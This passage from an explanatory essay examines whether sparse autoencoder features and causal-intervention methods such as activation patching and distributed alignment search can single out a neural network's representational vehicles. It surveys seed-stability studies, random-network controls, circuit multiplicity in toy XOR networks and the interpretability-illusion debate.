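An SAE's entries have no fixed order, so entry 500 in one dictionary might correspond to entry 9,000 in another. Researchers usually compare entries by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most of these studies count two entries as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

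Matches at this level almost never happen by chance. In a layer with 768 units, even the closest of 30,000 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with a given entry. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this by rotating one dictionary at random before comparing it with another, and found that no entry reached a similarity of 0.7.

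The threshold is still a convention. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used 0.7 for one language model and 0.4 for another, after exploring the data from each. Some researchers require the encoder weights, which determine when an entry is active, to match as well as the decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a looser and a stricter figure, and ignores the sign of the cosine, so opposite directions count as a match.

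### How many entries come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had about 33,000 entries and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An entry counted as shared if a single entry in the other SAE matched both its encoder and decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with 131,000 entries shared 30%.

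The larger model also had a larger dictionary, so the drop from 42% to 30% doesn't show that larger models have less determinate features. In separate tests on one model, Pythia 160M, adding dictionary entries reduced the overlap. Allowing more entries to be active at once also reduced it, while longer training increased it.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of an SAE's entries had no match in any of the other eight. If every entry had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So the 42% is an average over entries, some of which recur much more reliably than others.

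Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at recognising the texts that activated the entry. The entry paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words. Shared entries were easier to interpret on average, but an entry with a clear description can still be missing from another SAE.

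The type of SAE makes a large difference. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs that used a penalty to keep strengths low than between top-k SAEs, which keep only the k largest strengths. Earlier researchers had found over 90% overlap on GPT-2 using a penalty and smaller dictionaries. Lim and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on Pythia-70M, a smaller model. With 64 active entries, about 64% of the entries in one SAE had a match in both of the others, compared with 56% with 128 active entries and 3% with 256. Many entries in the last group were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

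These differences make it harder to claim that the entries are the network's vehicles. The network was the same whether the SAE used 64 entries per token or 256, so at least some of the variation comes from the SAE.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also have to choose how many entries a dictionary has. Some had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain all of a network's true features, each as a separate entry. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 entries, trained on one layer of GPT-2, and two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

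Researchers inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error meant that the new entry supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise meant that it duplicated something already there. One dictionary with 1,536 entries had an entry for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest entry in the 768-entry dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary was incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 entries had no close counterpart in it.

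Larger dictionaries add missing entries, but they also combine entries that a smaller dictionary keeps separate. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination.

An SAE can learn an entry for *blue square* even if the network treats colour and shape separately, because training penalises the total strength of the entries used. Suppose *blue* is the direction (1, 0) and *square* is (0, 1), so a blue square produces the activation vector (1, 1). Separate entries reconstruct this vector with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single *blue square* entry pointing along (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of only 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the combined entry has the lower penalty.

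Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the directions in a 49,152-entry dictionary. This "meta-SAE" broke an entry for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E, among others. The researchers also gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the entry from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

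They conclude that SAEs do not find a unique, complete set of indivisible units, and advise researchers to choose an SAE size that suits the task. Their evidence against indivisible entries is good, but an entry with parts could still be a vehicle. Readers treat "blackbird" as one word even though it contains two others, and later layers might similarly respond to the Einstein direction as a whole. The parts the meta-SAE found also accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

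This fits what Mace calls vehicle indefinity, which is not knowing where a vehicle ends. Two dictionaries could both show that something in the layer carries information about blue squares, while one represents it as a single vehicle and the other as two.

### Meaningful entries from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an entry that responds to a recognisable concept shows that the network learned that concept. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, replaced the trained weights with random ones so that the networks had learned nothing, and trained SAEs on them.

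A language model then described what activated each entry. To score a description, the researchers marked tokens in several texts and asked the language model whether they were the ones the description predicted. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, although the gap was wider for the smaller models. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

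The control suggests an explanation. A random network has learned nothing about the word "river", but it starts from the same vector whenever the word appears, and its fixed weights transform that vector. An SAE can therefore learn an entry that is active for "river", and the description of that entry will be accurate. But nothing uses the activity to guide behaviour, so it isn't a representation by Thomson and Piccinini's criteria.

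Heap and colleagues did find that in trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked more abstract properties. Entries in random networks continued to respond to one token or a few. So the test shows only that a high interpretability score isn't enough to establish that SAEs find something real in trained networks, not that they find nothing real.

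In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network but randomised part of the SAE. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, training could move them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. They tested these SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing specific facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. They reconstructed activations less well, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%.

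An SAE has tens of thousands of directions, so it can apparently describe a layer fairly well even if training does little to select them. Its success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the network uses those directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers each, which they made by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions. Some directions occurred far more often than others. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth type, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none.

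In this experiment, a definite set of directions generated the data, and most of the SAEs failed to identify it. Their failure on a real network therefore doesn't show that the network has no determinate vehicles, because the indeterminacy could be epistemic.

### The same plane from different directions

When an entry does not reappear in a new SAE, the new SAE may have failed to capture something, or it may represent the same thing with different directions. Suppose dictionary A has the three directions from the superposition example, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane, and dictionary B has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either dictionary can reconstruct any point in the plane by adding at most two of its directions with non-negative strengths. The table shows how for three points at distance 1 from the centre.

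| Angle of the point | Strengths in dictionary A | Strengths in dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 of the 0° direction | 1 of 60° and 1 of 300° |
| 60° | 1 of 0° and 1 of 120° | 1 of the 60° direction |
| 90° | 0.58 of 0° and 1.15 of 120° | 1.15 of 60° and 0.58 of 180° |

Every direction in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in B, so the highest cosine similarity is cos 60° = 0.5. The dictionaries therefore share no features under the 0.7 rule, although they describe the same plane with the same accuracy.

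The threshold can also produce the opposite error. If B were A rotated by a random angle, each direction in A would be between 0 and 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in B. That angle would be small enough to count as a match about three-quarters of the time. Whether the features counted as shared would then depend only on the rotation.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer, each with 16,384 entries and a different seed. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

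Few entries were near the average. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings.

The stable entries also mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers replaced the layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction that left out either stable or unstable entries. They removed four unstable entries for every stable one, because unstable entries were active less than half as often. Removing the unstable entries still affected next-token predictions much less.

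The best support for vehicle realism from the seed experiments is that many directions recur in almost every run, and that these directions carry most of the information GPT-2 needs for its predictions.

The directions of the unstable entries changed with the seed, but they stayed in much the same subspace. (A subspace is a flat part of the state space that passes through the origin, such as a line or plane, but it can have many more dimensions.) Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best contained all the unstable directions from one SAE, and it also fit the unstable directions from other SAEs well.

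To show how this could arise, they generated data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were unrestricted, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds consistently recovered the first 80. Directions from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs approximately recovered the plane itself.

The subspace in GPT-2 was far larger than a plane: by the researchers' measure, the unstable entries took up about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or roughly 460. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap between seeds is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable entry in a real model arises this way.

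### Why the type of SAE matters

The plane example also suggests why some SAEs are more stable than others. If most activation vectors lay near 0, 120 and 240 degrees, an SAE with a penalty would favour dictionary A, because A can reconstruct those vectors with a lower total strength. A top-k SAE that allows two active entries would favour neither dictionary, since both reconstruct every vector exactly. It would favour A again if it allowed only one active entry. So a tighter limit on active entries can make the result less dependent on the seed.

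Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern on GPT-2. The table below includes JumpReLU, a type of SAE that learns a separate activation threshold for each entry.

| Type of SAE | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
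| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAE with a penalty was the most stable but explained the least variance. It might be more stable because it finds directions the network favours, or because its training objective favours one of several descriptions that fit, and the table is consistent with both explanations.

With more training, the unstable share of top-k entries fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, even though the entries could still get high interpretability scores. The stable entries therefore depend on something that GPT-2 learned, and not only on the text and the SAE.

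A realist could conclude that the vehicle is sometimes a whole subspace rather than a direction within it. That would make the vehicle easier to re-identify across training runs, but if later layers respond to particular directions in the subspace, treating it as a single vehicle leaves out differences that affect the network's computation. Later layers might instead use only an activation's position in the subspace, for example to rotate the days of the week around a circle. There may then be no fact about which directions in the subspace are the features.

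### Direction, activity and effect

An entry has a direction, a pattern of activity across inputs, and an effect on the network's output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that entries from two SAEs can have the same direction but completely different activity, or the same activity but completely different directions, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation vector perfectly.

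Suppose *blue* and *square* always occur together and with equal strength. The *blue* entry in one dictionary is then active on the same inputs as the *square* entry in another, although their directions are at right angles. Or suppose each dictionary has two entries with the same direction, one active only on English text and the other only on French. The English entry from one dictionary and the French entry from the other then have a cosine similarity of 1 but are never active together.

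Entries can also have the same effect despite pointing in different directions. In the small network with units A and B, one later unit computed A − B. Raising A by 1 increases that unit's activity by 1, and so does lowering B by 1, although the two changes are at right angles in the state space. The changes are equivalent for that unit by Drayson's criterion, but not by the usual test, cosine similarity.

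Entries that match in direction are often active on the same tokens too. Lim and colleagues found that the activity of matched stable entries on Pythia-70M had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for an entry's second-best match. This is good evidence that the matches are not just neighbouring directions that happened to pass the threshold.

Lim and colleagues found that entries with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear in other SAEs, and that matches in crowded areas agreed slightly better in activity. They had expected isolated directions to be the most stable, since every SAE would have to find them, while a crowded part of the state space would leave more freedom. One possible explanation for the result is that networks represent important concepts in crowded areas, and every SAE has to describe those concepts.

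Suvorikova and colleagues suggest treating sameness as a matter of degree. Their method divides each entry's activity among its counterparts in the other dictionary, accounting for all the activity on both sides. In a toy language model trained on children's stories, they compared two entries that both responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, the second entry covered most of what the first did and much more. The method assigned about 99% of the first entry's activity to the second, but this made up only about 55% of the second entry's activity.

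A yes-or-no answer would hide that relationship. The percentages also depend on the texts and on the standard of similarity, which here was activity. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the percentages don't by themselves show that two entries have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

### Making the dictionary repeatable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tried to design an SAE that gives the same result every time it is trained. They call an SAE identifiable if two training runs, given unlimited data, would produce nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from the order and signs of the entries.

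Even if two SAEs learn the same directions, they can differ on which features are present in a given vector. Suppose both have the same dictionary, with entries for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and each may use two entries at a time. One could reconstruct the vector (2, 1) as 2 of the first entry plus 1 of the second. The other could use 1 of the first plus 1.41 of the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but they use different features. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries always allow this kind of disagreement.

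They also prove that the directions and strengths are nearly determined under the following conditions:

1. Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation vector accurately.
2. If we combine the entries that are active for any two inputs, the directions in the combined set are nearly at right angles to one another.
3. The entries occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and their strengths vary enough.

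As the reconstruction error approaches zero, so do the differences between the two SAEs. But the second condition rules out the troublesome plane, because three directions in a plane can't all be at or near right angles to each other. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the kind of structure that Gerasimov and colleagues think causes much of the instability. Barez and colleagues likewise think that directions in large language models probably overlap too much for the classical guarantees to hold.

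Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE in three ways to get closer to these conditions. They allowed negative strengths, so that one entry could represent both a property and its opposite. They penalized active directions that were far from right angles to each other, and they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over several steps. SAEs with all three changes agreed almost perfectly with each other on artificial data with randomly chosen directions, but the gains on Pythia-160M were mixed.

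| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Average cosine similarity of matched entries | Overlap in active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The overlap is the number of entries active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. The SAE with all three changes had the lowest error but was slightly less repeatable than the ordinary one. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. On DINOv2, a vision model, the version with negative strengths and the penalty had the highest overlap, 0.585, compared with 0.519 for the ordinary SAE.

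### Would a stable dictionary be the network's own?

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs, because two conflicting accounts of a network's mechanism can't both be right. That is reasonable if each dictionary is supposed to list the parts of the mechanism. But dictionaries A and B in the plane both correctly describe where the activations lie, and they conflict only if someone claims that their particular directions are the vehicles.

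Repeatability is also easy to get without discovering anything. If two researchers froze their dictionaries at the same random directions, every entry would match perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries frozen at random directions as one of their baselines. Sharing a random seed is less extreme, but it may already have misled researchers. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching entries between neighbouring layers probably depended on this.

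Researchers can also select for stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several SAEs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and used them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one, and its entries were more stable. This makes it a better tool, but the procedure does not test whether later layers use the chosen directions separately.

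A more drastic option is to change the network. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that further trains a language model together with an SAE whose directions must be at right angles to each other. Every activation vector then has only one description in terms of the SAE's dictionary. These directions are much more plausible vehicles, because the researchers have built the model around them. But we learn little from this about which vehicles the original model had.

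Barez and colleagues advise researchers using ordinary SAEs to report how stable the entries are and to present them as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. Paulo and Belrose call the entries a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the state space. Both positions are compatible with realism about vehicles, since a network could have determinate vehicles that an SAE describes only approximately.

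### Finding matches in other models

Finding a matching feature in another model would be even stronger evidence, but this is harder to test. Two language models may have different numbers of units in a layer, in which case the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Even if the numbers are equal, the axes may not correspond. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem by comparing distances within each network. Researchers who want to match individual features usually compare when the features are active, or learn a mapping between the models.

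Lim and colleagues cite earlier work by Lan and colleagues, who found that the dictionaries of different language models have similar overall structure, especially in the middle layers. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses a single dictionary for several models. Learned adapters translate each model's activations into a shared space, where one SAE represents each activation with 32 of its 32,768 entries. When two models received the same input, they shared about 24 of their 32 active entries, or about 0.6 of all the entries active in either model. One entry responded to numbers in every model, and another to a range of words for nationalities.

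The overlap was just as high for OLMo, a language model that wasn't used to train the SAE. This is impressive because the SAE couldn't have adjusted its entries to OLMo. But OLMo's activations still passed through an adapter, which can make two models look more alike than they are. The result shows that the models hold much of the same information in forms that an adapter can align, but not that each has a separate vehicle for nationalities.

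Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested whether an activation vector translated from one model to another also has the right effect. He trained a small network to convert the first model's vector for a question into the second model's. For three pairs of models, the converted vector was closer to the correct vector than to 19 others 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. He then inserted converted vectors into the second model while it was writing an answer and checked whether the answer was closest to the original question.

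This worked for only one pair. With Qwen2-0.5B as the source and Phi-3-mini as the target, the answer matched the question in 23% of 30 trials, and in none when he inserted the vector for a different question. The answer never matched in either pair with Mistral-7B as the target. Cárdenas Piepereit describes the successful case as the transfer of a "representational vehicle", by which he means an activation pattern with a demonstrable effect on the output. He doesn't claim that meaning was transferred.

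The models were small by AI standards and several years old, the effect was barely statistically significant, and the experiment transferred whole activation vectors rather than SAE entries. Still, the failures with Mistral-7B show that a good match between activations doesn't guarantee a model will use the transferred state the same way.

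## Whether causal experiments single out one vehicle

A part of a network can correlate perfectly with a content and still have no effect on what the network does. Such a part can't be the content's vehicle if vehicles are to explain behaviour, so researchers have to find out whether the network uses it, most directly by changing it and seeing what happens. Mace doubts that neuroscientists can do this cleanly in a brain, but in an artificial network a researcher can stop the computation partway, overwrite a single number and let the rest run as usual. If causal experiments can single out a vehicle in any system, they should be able to do so in an artificial network.

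### Swapping one value

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record the value of some internal part. They then run it on another input, the base, but replace that part's value with the recorded one.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Hidden units U and W both compute a + b, and hidden unit V copies c. The output unit adds U and V, and W has no effect on it because the weight from W is zero. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7.

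| Run | U | W | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 9 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Base with the source's U | 9 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Base with the source's W | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

A linear probe could read a + b from W just as well as from U, but the swaps show that the network uses only U.

Swaps can also help identify the network's algorithm. The network might add a and b first and then c, or add b and c first and then a. We can make the same kind of swap in each algorithm. In the first, replacing a + b with the source's value gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the second, replacing b + c gives 12 + 1 = 13. Swapping U gave 12, so U behaves as a + b does in the first algorithm.

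The theory behind this comparison is causal abstraction, which *Parasite Features* (2026) describes as defining when two causal models are equivalent. Here the models are a network and an algorithm it might implement. Roughly, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers score a proposed mapping by its interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

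### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

A perfect score would single out a vehicle if only one part of the network could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They call a method of explanation identifiable if only one explanation of a given behaviour meets its standards.

Their main example was exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Here are two ways to compute it from simpler gates:

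1. (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
2. (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

| A | B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas always give the same answer, but they compute different intermediate values. After its first step, the first formula no longer distinguishes the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0, while the second distinguishes them until the end. So it seems there should be a fact about which formula a network uses and which units hold the intermediate values.

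The network in their example had two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in two ways:

1. They tried every circuit in the network and kept the ones that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. For each of these, they listed the gates that its units could be computing.
2. They took a formula, assigned its intermediate gates to units in every way they could, and kept the assignments, or mappings, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

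The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula. The researchers knew every weight, so poor measurement can't be why they found so many explanations. They lacked a standard for choosing between them.

Many of these explanations hardly conflict, however. A circuit doesn't have to be minimal to count, so adding a harmless connection to one produces another. Mace would call this vehicle indefinity, since the two circuits differ only in where their boundaries lie. Many readings also differ only in situations that never arise. In another of their networks, one unit receives the results of NOT (A AND B) and NOT (A OR B), and could be read as either an OR gate or a copy of the first result. The two readings differ only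 when the first result is 0 and the second is 1, and no input produces that combination.

Other explanations differ only in their labels. The same network had perfect mappings for NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B) and for NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)). One pair of units can hold the intermediate values for both formulas if we swap 1 and 0. A realist about vehicles can accept this, just as Egan can accept that an AND gate becomes an OR gate if we swap true and false. But the first formula also has another perfect mapping, in which a different unit holds the value of A OR B, so its two perfect mappings identify different vehicles.

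The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. The medians from the circuit search are undercounts, because it covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit.

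The researchers trained networks with three units per layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change beyond that. They had expected a drop because a network with several tasks has to use its units more efficiently.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Its early layers, with 128 units each, were too big to search, but its last few layers had only three units each and contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the early layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

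XOR has only four inputs, so a perfect score for one variable in these toy networks rests on just 16 pairs of base and source inputs. A language model handles far more varied inputs, and each one is another chance to rule out a wrong explanation. Fewer explanations passed when a network had several tasks, which suggests that this variety would help. But more passed as networks grew, and the experiments can't show which effect would be stronger in a large model.

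Newer work on language models suggests that the problem remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures that are functionally interchangeable, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a concept's circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

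The results also depend on the size of the units that make up a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, are consistent but not specific, because circuits for unrelated tasks contain largely the same components. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but not consistent. Using SAE entries doesn't solve the problem, because the entries vary from one SAE to another, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that they leave the mechanism underdetermined.

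### A pathway that normally does nothing

Swapping single units will miss a content that many units carry together. Researchers therefore often swap only an activation vector's position along one direction, v:

h_new = h_base + (p_source − p_base)v

Here v has length 1, and each p is the projection of an activation vector onto v. Distributed alignment search learns v by adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs an algorithm predicts.

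Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can create a variable that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when we take hidden values from a run with x = 5 (the source) and put them into a run with x = 1 (the base).

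| What we swap | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works as well as swapping the third unit, although swapping the first or second unit alone doesn't change the output. The first unit's activity differs between the two inputs, and the last swap turns part of that difference into activity in the second unit, which changes the output.

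Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The model completes them using the position of the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this position in an MLP layer, a block that applies a nonlinear function to each unit. They also looked for a direction in the residual stream. Earlier researchers had found that the MLP layer contributes little to the task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared after each swap. A figure above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

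| Place | Whole activation vector | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, swapping the learned direction worked much better than swapping the whole vector that contains it, and most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that later layers can't read. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. "Disconnected" is less exact there because every part of the residual stream is read by some later component, so the researchers counted a part as disconnected if the three attention heads that do most to select the name can't read it.

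In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues think the shift in preference is still significant, because several components normally contribute to the signal and three shifts of this size would change the answer.

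Wu and colleagues also apply the test for illusions to the toy network. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether a swap along the remainder still works. The third unit's direction was supposed to be genuine, but it fails the test. Its remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure holds only if the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. The formula for the swap requires a length of 1, and rescaling the direction to that length returns the output to 5. But rescaling has the same effect on the supposedly illusory direction. Both directions pass the test with rescaling and fail without it, so the test can't tell them apart in this network.

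Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer would give the illusory direction the role of the genuine one. They think it is real in GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix the activity of an MLP layer with the residual stream. They admit that they can't define the true explanation, and that the MLP layer might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out. But they still found illusory directions after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones. This seems to be the best argument that the direction isn't a vehicle, because a direction that exists whatever the layer has learned is no evidence that the layer learned to carry the name's position.

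The two groups agree about the residual stream. Wu and colleagues found that a direction there carried the position after the same layer, with about 70% accuracy. No single attention head in that layer was enough to carry it. The two most important heads together stayed below 20% accuracy, which rose as the researchers added more heads. The vehicle at that point may be the joint activity of many heads.

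Méloux and colleagues think the dispute ends once each side says what its explanation is for, since a learned direction can still help predict and control the model. That may settle whether the method is useful, but it doesn't show whether the network itself uses the direction.

### A map that fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search in effect rotates a layer's activation vector and swaps some of the new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers can replace the rotation with any reversible function, which the paper calls an alignment map. Researchers apply the map to the activation vector, swap some of the resulting numbers, apply the map in reverse, and run the rest of the network.

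They prove that under certain conditions, some alignment map will match a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The conditions are fairly mild:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
3. Every layer has, for each possible output, some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.
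5. The network performs the task correctly.

An unrestricted map can succeed by carrying out the algorithm itself, as a huge look-up table. Under the second condition, the activation vector identifies the input, so the map can put the algorithm's intermediate value for that input in the coordinates that researchers will swap, and the input's identity in the others. After a swap, the coordinates contain the source's intermediate value and the base's identity, which together determine the algorithm's answer. The inverse map then only has to output an activation vector that leads to that answer, and the third condition guarantees that one exists.

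A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that it can be learned, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps. They first used a small network that received four vectors and judged whether the first two and the last two were either both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. With rotations, the score for an algorithm that compares each pair separately fell in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the results of the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the score was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the results were held. Even an untrained network scored over 80%.

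The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using sentences like the ones about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Models with random weights got a perfect score at every size, although they had learned nothing and so didn't meet the fifth condition.

The researchers tested these maps on new sentences, but those sentences used familiar names. When they used one set of names for training and another for testing, the maps failed. The perfect score therefore seems to show that a map can learn how a random network happens to encode particular names and then carry out the algorithm itself. The researchers also could not match every algorithm in practice. In the small network, the score for an algorithm that only stored the first vector stayed around 50%, probably because their maps were too simple.

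### Putnam's rock

This result resembles an older argument about computers. In the 1980s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second. We can define A as the rock's state in the first or third second, and B as its state in the second or fourth. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine does.

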